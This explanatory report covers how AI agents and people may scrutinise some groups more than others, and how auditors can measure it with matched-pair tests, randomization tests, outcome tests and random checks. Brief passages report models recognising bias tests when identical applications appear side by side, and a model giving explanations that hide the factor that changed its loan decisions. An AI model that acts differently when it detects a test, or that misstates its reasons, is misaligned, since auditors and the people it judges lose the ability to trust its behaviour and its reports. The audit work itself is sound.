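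The extra attention from landlords may have helped minority applicants. An invitation rate of 41% suggests that the typical landlord placed them just below the threshold, the middle case, where attention helps. The gap in invitations between majority and minority applicants was 23 percentage points when the emails included a link to the website, down from 37 when they did not. The website described a non-smoker with a steady income, so landlords who read it mostly found reassuring information.

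### Equal attention that leaves discrimination in place

Equal amounts of checking do not guarantee equal treatment either. Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025), in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, paid 3,200 people online to judge whether candidates had scored in the top half on a short maths and science test. Each evaluator saw a candidate's gender and a few irrelevant preferences, such as whether the candidate preferred lions or tigers. Evaluators also knew what share of the men and of the women in the candidate pool had scored in the top half. The four pools had shares of 60% for both genders, 40% for both, 60% for men and 40% for women, and the reverse.

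Half the evaluators could buy up to five clues about each candidate at 5 cents each, and the other half had to look at all five. A clue was positive for 75% of candidates above the bar and 25% of those below it. A correct judgement could earn $7 and a wrong one 50 cents. For a candidate with a 60% chance of being above the bar, a single clue raises the chance of a correct judgement from 60% to 75%, which is worth about 98 cents and costs 5 cents.

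People still bought too few clues. They bought none in about a quarter of cases and 2.3 on average, whereas someone maximising their expected earnings would always have bought at least 3. This is a problem for the model of Bartoš and colleagues, in which people choose the best amount of information given its cost. Skipping clues did not save time, because the researchers gave evaluators a dull task for each one they skipped. But Coffman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure the mental effort of using a clue.

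Evaluators showed no overall bias for or against women, but comparisons between the genders biased their judgments. When 60% of one gender's candidates were above the bar, evaluators who could choose how many clues to buy judged 67% of that gender's candidates to be above it if the other gender's share was 40%, but only 61% if it was also 60%. When a gender's share was 40%, they judged 40% of its candidates to be above the bar if the other gender's share was 60%, and 46% if it was also 40%. In each comparison, the candidates had the same chance of being above the bar and produced the same clues on average, so the other gender's share should have made no difference.

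The number of clues that evaluators bought did not differ significantly between pools with equal and unequal groups, so an auditor who compared only the average amount of checking would have found no difference. But evaluators wanted more clues before they would place a candidate above the bar if the candidate came from the weaker group rather than the stronger one. Similarly, an agent could make the same number of tool calls for two groups and still require more evidence from one before deciding in its favour.

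Requiring all five clues cut the error rate from 25% to 16%, and the comparison no longer significantly affected final judgements. This suggests a minimum number of checks could also help an agent, but the subjects were people, and a language model might use the extra information differently. Comparisons also still affected how people interpreted individual clues. After a negative clue, for example, they remained more optimistic about a candidate whose group had the advantage.

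### Unequal attention and unequal effort

*Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (Echenique and Li, 2022) adds the possibility that people expect unequal scrutiny and adjust their effort in response. In its model, an employer promotes one of two workers, Michael or Wendy, who start out identical. Each can work hard or slack. All else equal, they would rather slack, but hard work raises their chance of being productive. The employer can't observe productivity directly and has to pay for information about it.

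Suppose Michael works hard and is productive with probability 0.8, while Wendy doesn't and is productive with probability 0.6. The employer can now safely promote Michael by default, and saves attention by looking mainly for cases in which Wendy is clearly better. In the paper's example, the employer promotes Michael 98% of the time when only he is productive, 74% when they are equally productive, and 9% when only she is. Before accounting for the effort of scrutiny, this is nearly as profitable as having perfect information, with an average productivity of 0.90 compared with 0.92.

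Wendy then has less reason to work hard. Her effort would raise her own chance of being productive by 0.2, but much of the time Michael would be productive too, and the employer would usually promote him anyway. Her chance of promotion would rise by

$$0.2 \times [\,0.8 \times (0.98 - 0.74) + 0.2 \times (0.74 - 0.09)\,] \approx 0.064.$$

The paper prints 0.081 for this figure, which doesn't match the probabilities it gives. Michael's chance would fall by about 0.098 if he slacked. Both figures for Wendy are lower, so at some costs of effort Michael works and Wendy doesn't. The employer's low expectation of Wendy is then accurate, but only because the employer gives her so little attention.

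Echenique and Li prove that this outcome requires that assessing workers be neither very easy nor very difficult for the employer. If it is easy enough, the employer judges both workers carefully and both work hard. If it is difficult enough, the employer is unlikely to notice either worker's effort. Making assessment easier can therefore create discrimination where there was none, if it goes from very difficult to moderately difficult. Over part of the middle range, the employer also earns more by discriminating than by treating the two alike, and so has no financial reason to stop.

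The paper is purely theoretical. For the same thing to happen with an AI agent, people would need to know or guess how it treats their group and adjust their behaviour. Contributors to a software project might, for instance, put less work into their changes if they believed the reviewing agent would skim them. That is plausible, but establishing it would take months of observation, and a test that submits invented cases to an agent couldn't detect it.

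### Habits formed from early luck

A decision maker can also begin with no stereotype and acquire one by chance. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave language models a game that psychologists had used with people. The model plays a hiring consultant in the invented Toma City, whose residents belong to four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, a job comes up, one applicant from each group applies, and the model picks one. It then learns whether the hire succeeded and scores a point if so. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job, but the model isn't told this.

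The first Tufa hired as a doctor will therefore probably do well. If a model hires another Tufa doctor because of this, that doctor will probably do well too, and the model gets no evidence that a Weki would have done equally well. This is the selective labels problem from the previous section, except that here the decision maker creates the gaps in its own evidence with each hire.

The jobs fall into four classes, according to whether people associate them with high or low competence and with high or low warmth. Doctors are high on both, for example, and janitors low on both. The researchers' main measure, the stratification index, records how far each group's hires are concentrated in a few classes. For a single game it is

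$$\text{SI} = 2 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{g} H(p_g), \qquad H(p_g) = -\sum_{j} p_{gj} \log_2 p_{gj},$$

where $p_{gj}$ is the share of group $g$'s hires that were in job class $j$. The index is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes, and 2 if each group only ever gets one class of job. Picking at random gives about 0.25, because ten or so hires per group never spread out perfectly.

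People scored 0.84, while the most capable models in the study averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83, and the lowest score among these models was 0.89, for Qwen 2.5 72B when it reasoned in writing before each choice. On a separate measure of how much the groups' job mixes differed, the models also averaged higher than people, at 0.69 against 0.56. Newer and larger models separated the groups more than their predecessors did. Claude Sonnet 4's index was over eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku when both answered without written reasoning. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may score differently.

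The biases seem to form during the games rather than come from hidden associations with the invented names. Which group ended up in which jobs varied from one game to the next, about as much as it did for people. When Wu and colleagues asked the models for a single first choice, with no results to learn from, the index across many choices was lower than random picking would give.

Every strategy in this game earns 36 points on average, so always hiring Tufa doctors doesn't lower a model's expected score. The model has no incentive to try other groups unless someone provides one. Wu and colleagues suggest that more capable models may stratify more because they track past results more closely, which is usually an advantage.

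This is direct evidence about language models, but it concerns who gets which job. The models couldn't read a file, ask a question or stop early. An agent looking for fraud faces a similar choice, since it learns only about the people it checks, and finding fraud early in one group might lead it to check that group more. However, most fraud checks find nothing, whereas most hires in the game succeed. Wu and colleagues also ran the game with a 10% chance of success, which is closer to fraud checking. The models tried more groups and separated them less, though by very different amounts. Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.23 when it answered directly and 0.31 when it reasoned first. The headline scores therefore probably overstate how strongly the same habit would form in fraud checks.

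More information about individuals also helped. In a version of the task about settling refugees in Canadian cities, adding each person's age and education reduced the index by 0.70 on average. Adding hair colour and tattoo shape reduced it by 0.42, so models relied less on the group label when the added facts were relevant than when they were irrelevant. Some models still relied on ethnicity even with the relevant facts.

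Of the remedies that Wu and colleagues tried, paying for exploration worked best. They offered a bonus for each hire, equal to

$$\frac{1}{1 + n},$$

where $n$ is the number of people from that group whom the model had already hired for that class of job. The first Weki hired into a class earns a full extra point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. With this bonus almost every model scored below both the random level and people playing for the same bonus, although Gemini 2.5 Flash remained biased. Asking the models to be fair, or telling them that the city valued diversity, helped less and less reliably. So did making their choices more random by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. It produced a significant reduction in only one of the four models tested.

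When the researchers secretly made each group suited to one class of job, the bonus lowered the number of successful hires by discouraging correct choices. An operator usually doesn't know whether real differences between groups exist, and so can't tell in advance whether such a bonus will correct a false belief or discourage choices based on a true one.

### Checks that produce the case for more checks

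Organisations keep records of the evidence, and those records influence later decisions, whereas in the hiring game the evidence disappears when the game ends. Predictive policing is the best-known example of records having this effect. Software that used past crime records to direct patrols could send officers back to the same neighbourhoods, where they recorded more crime because they were there to see it. Wu and colleagues link their results to earlier research on this problem, including a 2018 study of such feedback loops by Ensign and colleagues.

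The insurer example from the previous section shows how the loop works. The insurer's agent found 2 frauds in 100 checks on group A and 6 in 300 checks on group B, although fraud was equally common in both. Suppose the agent divides next year's 400 checks in proportion to the frauds it found in each group. It will again make 100 checks on A and 300 on B, and again find about 2 and 6. The original imbalance will continue indefinitely, and each new year of data will seem to support it.

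The imbalance grows if the agent gives the group with the higher fraud count a more than proportional share of checks. If it weights each group by the square of its fraud count, the split in the second year is 40 checks on A and 360 on B. By the third year it is about 5 and 395, and the agent learns almost nothing more about A.

The loop also doesn't need a biased start. If the agent made 200 checks on each group, it could find 2 frauds in one and 6 in the other by chance. If it then assigned its checks according to those counts, it would make that difference last, much as the models in Toma City did.

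The agent's error in this example is counting frauds without dividing by the number of checks. Hit rates are the same in both groups, so an agent that used them would have no reason to favour B. But hit rates only protect against the loop while the agent checks both groups often enough. Once it makes only 5 checks a year on A, it will usually find no fraud there, which makes A's hit rate zero.

A language model doesn't normally change between one case and the next, so a loop needs somewhere to store past results. An agent may keep notes across cases, as the models in the hiring game effectively did by rereading the results of earlier rounds. Its developer may train the next version on logs of which checks found something. Most simply, the case file may hold the past results. If an honest claimant's record shows an earlier investigation, an agent may treat it as a warning sign, even if the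 claimant was investigated only for belonging to a group the agent checked more. An agent with no memory of its own could take part in this loop, because the insurer's database would store the record. The arithmetic behind the loop is well established, but applying it to language-model agents that investigate people is still an inference from policing and from games like Toma City.

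## How can unequal scrutiny be measured?

An auditor who can submit invented cases to an AI agent can measure unequal scrutiny with a matched-pair test that counts the agent's steps. An auditor who has only the records of real cases must compare how often the agent checks each group and how often those checks find something. This approach requires stronger assumptions, and the simplest comparisons can misidentify which group the agent is biased against.

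### Running a process audit

To test the insurer's claims agent from the earlier examples, an auditor writes a set of claims that vary in size, damage and quality of evidence, then makes a copy of each claim for every group in the test, changing only the claimant's name. Each group has to appear on every claim, or the groups will be compared on different cases. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) ran into this problem in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* when they reran part of a hiring audit with reworded instructions. Black-coded names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white-coded names on a five-point scale, but the two sets of names had appeared on different applications. The gap shrank to about 0.01 points when the researchers compared ratings of the same applications.

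If the agent searches a real database for an invented claimant, it may find nothing, or find a stranger with the same name, and investigate further for that reason. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. In a claims audit, the tools should also return the same policy and claims history for every name. If the agent writes to the claimant, it should get a scripted reply with the same documents, whatever the name.

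Each copy goes to the agent in a separate session, because an agent that sees the copies together may recognize the test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave five models four applications side by side, identical except for the names, and the models ranked them equal every time. When asked an open question about what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, compared with 2% when the applications varied in quality.

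The auditor then runs every copy several times, because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. Morla and colleagues recommend 36 cases with three runs per name, which comes to 648 runs for six groups. In their simulations, this design has a 97% chance of detecting when one of the six groups shifts by half the standard deviation between repeated runs. If the number of checks on the same claim has a standard deviation of 2, that shift is one extra check. Rare steps need more runs. By the sample-size formula given earlier, telling a 10% flag rate from a 15% one takes almost 700 runs per group, or somewhat fewer with matched cases.

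The log should contain every tool call with its inputs and output, every message to the claimant, and every flag and escalation. It should also record why the run ended, to distinguish an agent that stopped because it was satisfied from one that ran out of permitted steps.

The auditor should choose the measures and tests before looking at the data. After seeing their data, Morla and colleagues changed their rule for which results to count as separate tests, and they disclosed the change. Four results were statistically significant under the new rule. Six would have been significant under the old rule, and three under a stricter correction.

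Auditors can also test an audit by planting a bias and checking that the audit finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to their rankings and recovered 0.48 of a planted gap of 0.50. With a planted gap of 0.10, they recovered 0.08, but the margin of error included zero, so an audit like theirs could miss a bias of that size. To plant a bias in a claims agent, the auditor could instruct it to request one extra document from claimants with certain names.

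### What to count

No single number covers every kind of scrutiny. In the table, $F$ is 1 if the agent flags the case, $Q$ is 1 if it requests information, and $E$ is 1 if it escalates to a human. Each is 0 otherwise. $C$ is the number of checks, $T$ is the number of steps before the agent stops, and $Y = 0$ means the case contains no real problem.

| Measure | Formula | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
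| Flag-rate gap | $P(F=1 \mid g) - P(F=1 \mid g')$ | A flag may lead to a quick lookup for one group and a full investigation for the other |
| Information-request gap | $\max_g P(Q=1 \mid g) - \min_g P(Q=1 \mid g)$ | A request for one photograph counts the same as five requests for private records |
| Checks per case | $\mathbb{E}[C \mid g]$ | Checks that help the person and checks that investigate them add to the same total |
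| Steps before stopping | $\mathbb{E}[T \mid g]$ | Failed tool calls add steps, and a cap on steps conceals differences above it |
| Escalation rate | $P(E=1 \mid g)$ | The human may be there to help or to investigate |
| Checks per innocent person | $\mathbb{E}[C \mid Y=0, g]$ | Real problems that the agent missed do not count |

More tool calls may mean that the agent is suspicious or careful, or that the case is harder. Xu and colleagues, whose X-ray agents made repeated calls for older and male patients, suggest that questions about these patients may take more effort to answer. Their data could not show whether this was the reason, because the questions concerned different patients with different X-rays.

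Both copies in a matched pair are equally hard, so case difficulty can't explain a difference in scrutiny between them. To separate suspicion from care, the auditor can sort the tools in advance into those for investigating the claimant, verifying the event, and helping the claimant get paid, then count how often the agent uses each kind. Some tools will still fit more than one category. A search of past claims could reveal fraud or show that the claimant is owed a discount, so the auditor may have to read what the agent did with the result.

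Two agents can also make the same calls in a different order. Xu and colleagues estimate, for each group, the probability that an agent goes from one tool to another:

$$p_{ij}^{(g)} = P(t_{k+1} = A_j \mid t_k = A_i,\ g).$$

They then subtract one group's table of probabilities from the other's. This might show that the claims agent goes straight from a weather lookup to payment 80% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. But with ten tools there are 100 such probabilities, so a few will differ noticeably by chance.

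Step counts need cleaning, but cleaning can remove evidence. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, deleted misclicks and repeated navigation caused by tool failures before counting steps. If a tool fails more often for one group, the deleted steps are part of what people in that group go through. An auditor can report the count with and without those steps.

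Checks per innocent person is the most direct measure of burden. It is easy to calculate in a matched-pair test because the auditor wrote the cases and knows which are honest. An auditor working from real records doesn't know which unchecked people are innocent, but this changes the result little if fraud is rare. In the earlier example, the agent checked 98 of the 980 honest claimants in group A and 294 of the 980 in group B, or 0.10 and 0.30 checks per innocent person. An auditor who treated everyone without proven fraud as honest would get 98/998 and 294/994, or 0.098 and 0.296.

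### The noise floor

The noise floor is how much a model's behavior differs when it is run again on an identical case, and it is high for agents. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each question, and the models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next word, does not remove this variation. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) explains that rounding errors and hardware differences can alter the model's output, and that tools can return slightly different results. A small difference early in the run then changes what the agent reads at every later step. Morla and colleagues sent one model the same request three times at temperature zero and got two different decisions.

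Yagubyan measures how alike two runs are by comparing their sequences of tools, $s$ and $s'$:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{EditDist}(s, s')}{\max(|s|, |s'|)}.$$

The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions or replacements of tool names needed to turn one sequence into the other. If one run looks up the policy, checks the weather and pays, and another also requests a licence before paying, the distance is 1 and the longer sequence has 4 steps, so the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Over ten runs of each of 19 tasks, six models from 2025 or earlier had an average similarity of 0.87, with 0.89 on clearly specified tasks and 0.79 on ambiguous ones. A claims audit will therefore probably have its highest noise floor on ambiguous claims, where the agent also has the most room to treat people differently.

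An auditor could apply the same formula to runs with different names. If those runs are as alike as repeated runs with one name, the name has not detectably changed the agent's sequence of tool calls. The auditor would need to compare the tools' inputs separately, because in Yagubyan's experiment they varied more than the sequences did. An agent could call the same search tool for everyone but search ten years of one group's records and two years of another's.

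### The trap in comparing six groups with two runs

Researchers can divide the spread between groups by the noise floor, which is the difference between repeated runs. Morla and colleagues prove that when there are more than two groups, a ratio well above 1 does not show that the groups differ by more than chance. In an earlier draft of their paper, they had mistakenly reported a ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of substantial disparity.

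The reason is that a range can only grow as more values enter it. Suppose an agent's check counts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and names have no effect. The difference between two runs averages $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $1.128\sigma$. With six runs, one for each name, the highest is on average $1.267\sigma$ above the mean and the lowest is equally far below it, so the range averages $2.534\sigma$. The ratio is

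$$\frac{2.534\,\sigma}{1.128\,\sigma} \approx 2.25.$$

If an agent ignores names and $\sigma$ is 2 checks, two runs under the same name differ by about 2.3 checks on average, while the most-checked and least-checked of six names differ by about 5.1. An auditor who compared these numbers would find a disparity more than twice as large as the noise, even though names had no effect on the agent.

The general formula has a simple explanation. Take any value $x$, and let $F(x)$ be the probability that a run gives a result of $x$ or less. The range of $k$ runs includes $x$ unless all of them fall below it, with probability $F(x)^k$, or all fall above it, with probability $(1-F(x))^k$. Adding up the chance of inclusion over all values of $x$ gives the average length of the range:

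$$\mathbb{E}[R_k] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left[1 - F(x)^k - (1 - F(x))^k\right] dx.$$

This holds for any distribution with a finite mean. If results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average range is 5/7 for six runs and 1/3 for two, a ratio of 2.14.

The same problem affects yes-or-no steps such as flags, and it is worse when those steps are rare. If the agent flags every claim with probability 0.1, two runs disagree 18% of the time ($2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9$), while six runs include at least one disagreement 47% of the time ($1 - 0.1^6 - 0.9^6$). Disagreement therefore appears 2.6 times as often with six runs as with two, even though there is no group effect.

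To correct this, the auditor can set the floor at the range that noise alone would produce across six values. If results are normally distributed, that means multiplying the two-run floor by 2.25. (Morla and colleagues write that the floor should be divided by this factor, which would make the error larger.) They used a better method, which doesn't assume a normal distribution. They drew six values of pure run-to-run noise from the repeated runs many times and averaged the ranges. They also scaled the noise to each case, since an agent may vary a great deal on a complicated claim and hardly at all on a simple one.

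Even the corrected ratio is useless for an agent that nearly always repeats itself, because the floor is then close to zero and dividing by it turns a trivial difference into an enormous ratio.

### Testing for a consistent pattern

McNemar's test is enough for a yes-or-no step and two groups. It uses only the pairs in which the agent treated the two copies differently. Suppose that, out of 200 pairs, the agent flags only B's copy in 12 and only A's copy in 3. If names had no effect, each of these 15 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) used this test to detect bias in models' decisions on job, loan and university applications.

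With more groups, or with counts instead of yes-or-no answers, Morla and colleagues use a within-set randomization test. If names have no effect, the results for one claim could just as well have landed on the names in any other order. The auditor therefore shuffles the names within each claim, recalculates the gap between groups, and repeats this thousands of times. With $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

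$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one}}{1 + B}.$$

Suppose an agent reviews eight claims, each presented once under name A and once under name B, and makes exactly one more check on B's copy every time. There are 256 ways to keep or swap the names across the eight claims, and only two of them produce a gap that large, so the p-value is close to 2/256, or 0.8%.

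The "gap" in this test has to depend on which name got which result. Morla and colleagues average each group's results over all the cases and take the range of those averages. If the same group gets the most checks in claim after claim, its average will stand out, and shuffling the names will usually break the pattern. The range within each claim wouldn't work, because shuffling doesn't change it. If the agent makes 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 7 checks under six names, the range is 5 however the names are shuffled, so every shuffle matches the real data and the p-value is always 1.

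The ratio and the randomization test can disagree, as they did in some of Morla and colleagues' results. When an agent's checking varies widely between names but no group is consistently checked more, the ratio is high but the test result is not significant. The ratio can be low and the result significant if the agent always checks the same group slightly more. Only this second case fits the definition of unequal scrutiny, so the randomization test matters more here. The size of the gap in checks shows whether the inequality is large enough to care about.

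### Hit rates and how they mislead

Real claims don't come in matched pairs, but an auditor who has only records can compare hit rates, an approach the economist Gary Becker originally proposed for lending. If an agent flags people in one group on weaker grounds, a larger share of its checks on that group should find nothing. The test is attractive because the auditor doesn't need to know everything the agent considered.

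The outcome test has a flaw called infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates it with police searches, and the same numbers can be applied to an agent that checks claims for fraud. Suppose groups A and B each file 1,000 claims, and 900 of the claims in each group have a 1% chance of being fraudulent. The other 100 have a 75% chance in A and a 50% chance in B. The agent checks every claim with at least a 10% chance of fraud, so it checks 100 claims from each group and finds about 75 frauds in A and 50 in B. B's lower hit rate makes the agent look too suspicious of B, though it applied the same standard to both groups.

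Equal hit rates can also hide a double standard. Suppose group A has 100 claims with a 49% chance of fraud and 100 with an 8% chance, while group B has 100 with a 90% chance and 100 with an 8% chance. The agent checks claims from A only if the chance of fraud is above 10%, but checks claims from B if it is above 5%. It therefore checks all of B's 8% claims and none of A's. It finds about 49 frauds in 100 checks on A and 98 in 200 checks on B, so the hit rate is 49% for both groups.

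Both errors arise because a hit rate averages over everyone the agent checked. The agent's standard shows only in the cases it just barely decided to check, while the average depends mostly on the rest, a problem called infra-marginality. Simoiu and colleagues address this with a threshold test, which estimates each group's standard and its spread of risk together. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and concluded that infra-marginality can distort hit-rate comparisons in practice. But the test has to assume a particular shape for the spread of risk. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) object in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* that the answer therefore depends partly on the assumptions.

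### Combining hit rates with check rates

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, offer a remedy called the robust outcome test, which needs only two numbers per group. It finds discrimination against a group if the agent checks its members more often and those checks succeed less often. If only one of these is true, the test is inconclusive.

If the agent checks B more often than A but with a lower hit rate, it must be applying a lower standard of suspicion to B. Suppose the standard for B were not lower. If B's members were on the whole less risky than A's, the agent should check them less often, but it checks them more often. If they were riskier, those above the standard should have a higher hit rate, but their hit rate is lower.

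The test assumes that, among people with a given risk $r$, the share who belong to B either only rises or only falls as $r$ increases. Gaebler and Goel found that this was approximately true in data on lending, law school admissions, bail and police stops, and that the test was still nearly always correct in simulations based on those data.

When applied to 2.8 million police stops in California in 2022, the test indicated that 33 of 56 law enforcement agencies discriminated against Black people in their searches, and that 32 discriminated against Hispanic people. Hit rates alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker grounds than Black people, which conflicts with most other research on policing.

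An inconclusive result on the robust test is not evidence of equal scrutiny. The test is inconclusive in both of the invented examples above, so it avoids the false accusation in the first but misses the double standard in the second. It would also miss the unequal checking by the insurer's agent, which checked a random 10% of one group and 30% of the other, because the hit rate was 2% in both groups.

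The test can give a wrong answer if it is much easier to tell guilty from innocent people in one group than in the other. Simoiu and colleagues constructed two situations in which the police search 71% of one group and 64% of the other, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. In the first situation, the police search people in the first group if their chance of guilt is at least 30%, and people in the second group if it is at least 35%. In the second situation, the thresholds are 30% for the first group and 25% for the second, so the second group is held to the lower standard. No test based only on search and hit rates can distinguish the two situations. This is a concern for AI agents because an agent with poor records on recent immigrants would find it harder to tell honest from dishonest claims among them.

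All these comparisons also require knowing who belongs to which group. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, doesn't observe taxpayers' race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives only a range, from 2.9 to 4.7, for the ratio of Black to non-Black taxpayers' audit rates.

### Comparing people with the same risk

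An auditor with detailed records can instead compare how often the agent checks people whose cases look alike, but it is hard to choose which facts to adjust for. If the records omit a relevant fact that the agent relied on, the auditor may blame bias for a difference that the fact explains. This error is omitted-variable bias. Adjusting for too much causes the opposite error, included-variable bias. If the agent flags certain postcodes for no good reason and most of their residents belong to group B, adjusting for postcode hides the disparity.

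Jung and colleagues propose risk-adjusted regression, which lets a fact count only as far as it predicts the problem that the check is meant to find. The auditor first uses all the available information to estimate each person's risk $\mu_i$, here the chance that a check would find fraud. The second step compares check rates between groups while adjusting for that risk and nothing else:

$$P(\text{person } i \text{ is checked}) = \text{logit}^{-1}\big(\theta_{g_i} + h(\mu_i)\big).$$

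The function $\text{logit}^{-1}$ converts any number into a probability, $h$ lets the rate of checks vary with risk, and $\theta$ is zero for the comparison group. A positive $\theta$ for group B means that the agent checks its members more often than equally risky members of the comparison group. The auditor then calculates how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to account for the gap.

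This method handles the hard case of postcodes by counting a postcode only to the extent that it helps predict fraud. Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people with the same estimated risk, and the gaps were much larger than those found by an ordinary regression that adjusted for every recorded fact.

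The first step is the weak point because an auditor can normally estimate the chance of finding fraud only from past checks, which the agent chose. This is known as the selective labels problem.

### Random checks

The only direct way to learn the truth about cases that an agent did not flag is to check some of them anyway. The choice must be random, because any other method of picking them could favour some kinds of cases over others. The auditor also has to know each case's chance of selection $p_i$. Each fraud then counts as $1/p_i$ frauds:

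$$\text{estimated number of frauds} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{checked}} \frac{y_i}{p_i},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the check finds fraud and 0 if not.

Suppose the agent flags 100 of 1,000 claims, and checks of all 100 find 20 frauds. The insurer also checks a random tenth of the 900 unflagged claims and finds 3 frauds. Multiplying those 3 by ten gives an estimated 30 frauds among the unflagged claims, so the estimated total is $20 + 30 = 50$, of which the agent caught 40%. The estimate is rough, since 3 frauds in 90 checks are compatible with anywhere from about 6 to 85 among the 900 unflagged claims. Repeating this for each group gives estimates of the detection rates missing from the insurer's records. The random checks also provide the data needed to estimate risk without relying on the agent's choices.

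The IRS has long audited a random sample of tax returns to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a study by academics and IRS staff, reports that the agency audits about 15,000 of these returns a year, almost line by line. The estimate leaves out the agency's ordinary audits, which target suspicious returns. The study also simulated a system that always audited the returns it predicted would yield the most. That system's estimates of total unpaid tax were substantially biased, but even a small number of random audits greatly reduced the bias.

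Random checks burden honest people by design, and critics of the IRS programme have objected to this. Henderson and colleagues propose a compromise that gives every return some chance of selection and riskier returns a higher one. Weighting each selected return by $1/p_i$, where $p_i$ is its chance of selection, keeps the estimate unbiased, although it varies more from sample to sample.

Random checks can also miss things. The IRS adjusts its results for underreporting that its examiners failed to detect, and the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that this adjustment raised one estimate from $145 billion to $278 billion. If examiners miss more in one group than another, random selection doesn't correct the difference. An insurer shouldn't let its agent carry out the random checks on its own, since the agent might look harder at some of the selected people than at others. It would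 be safer to have someone who can't see the claimant's name follow a fixed list of steps.

### What names and written reasoning fail to show

Morla and colleagues asked four language models and ten people what the names in their matched pairs suggested, to see how much they signalled besides race. Every model and person recognised the intended race of every name, but their impressions of social class closely followed race. Two of the models also assumed that people with the Hispanic-coded names were born abroad, in 70% and 100% of their answers, compared with at most 10% for the Black- and white-coded names. If a claims agent asked claimants with Hispanic names for more identity documents, an auditor couldn't tell whether the agent was responding to ethnicity, presumed poverty or presumed immigration status. The claimants would face extra scrutiny whatever the cause, but the right remedy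 might depend on which it was.

An auditor can prevent one odd name from deciding the result by using several names per group and by recalculating the result with each name left out in turn. An auditor can also vary the kind of cue. Arcuschin and colleagues signalled gender through pronouns, first names and explicit words. Longer cues are more noticeable, though, and may bring in other information. For example, a youth club on a CV may suggest leadership as well as religion.

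Counting an agent's steps is a better way to measure its scrutiny than relying on its own explanations. Arcuschin and colleagues changed one sentence about religion in otherwise identical loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, approved applicants of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, it mentioned religion as a reason in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair of responses, it described the same level of debt as an insurmountable problem for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other. A claims agent could likewise justify an extra check by citing an inconsistency that it had passed over in an otherwise identical claim.

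Reasoning length is no better a measure of effort. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) reports that the link between reasoning length and problem difficulty disappears on problems unlike those in the model's training data. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) points out that even where longer reasoning accompanies harder problems, length alone can't show whether a model is continuing the same process for longer or computing in a different way. Two pages of reasoning about one claimant and half a page about another are therefore weak evidence of unequal scrutiny. A request for three more documents is much stronger evidence, because the log records it and the claimant has to find them.

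## What have experiments on AI agents found?

Language models have recommended different medical tests and police responses for people whose cases were otherwise identical. The evidence is thinner for agents that work through a case step by step. In one experiment, models' requests for more information about job applicants did not differ reliably between groups. In another, agents that read chest X-rays used their tools in a different order for men and women, but the men and women had different X-rays, which may explain the difference. None of the experiments below shows an agent scrutinising identical people unequally and then making equal decisions about them.

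### Requests for more information

Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from four models: Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that they ran themselves. They wrote profiles of 24 job applicants, 12 loan applicants and 12 emergency patients. Each profile was 40 to 75 words and left out age, location and anything else that might suggest a group. They submitted each profile under names from six groups, with a separate call to the model for each name.

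In the version described earlier, the model could request one more piece of information, such as a reference check, but had to decide without it. No tool ran, so the request didn't delay the decision and couldn't change it. An agent might behave differently if the check took time and returned results.

Haiku's requests about job applicants were:

| Names typical of | Requests in 60 calls | Request rate | 95% interval |
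|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 10 | 16.7% | 9.3% to 28.0% |
| Black men | 8 | 13.3% | 6.9% to 24.2% |
| White men | 6 | 10.0% | 4.7% to 20.1% |
| White women | 5 | 8.3% | 3.6% to 18.1% |
| Hispanic women | 5 | 8.3% | 3.6% to 18.1% |
| Hispanic men | 5 | 8.3% | 3.6% to 18.1% |

The highest rate is twice the lowest, but there are only 39 requests in the whole table. The randomization test described in the previous section, which shuffles the names within each profile, gave a p-value of 0.78, so a gap this large would be common if names had no effect. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was also 8.3 percentage points for loan applicants and was 2.8 points for patients, and neither was distinguishable from chance. Llama's requests showed no reliable gap in any of the three fields.

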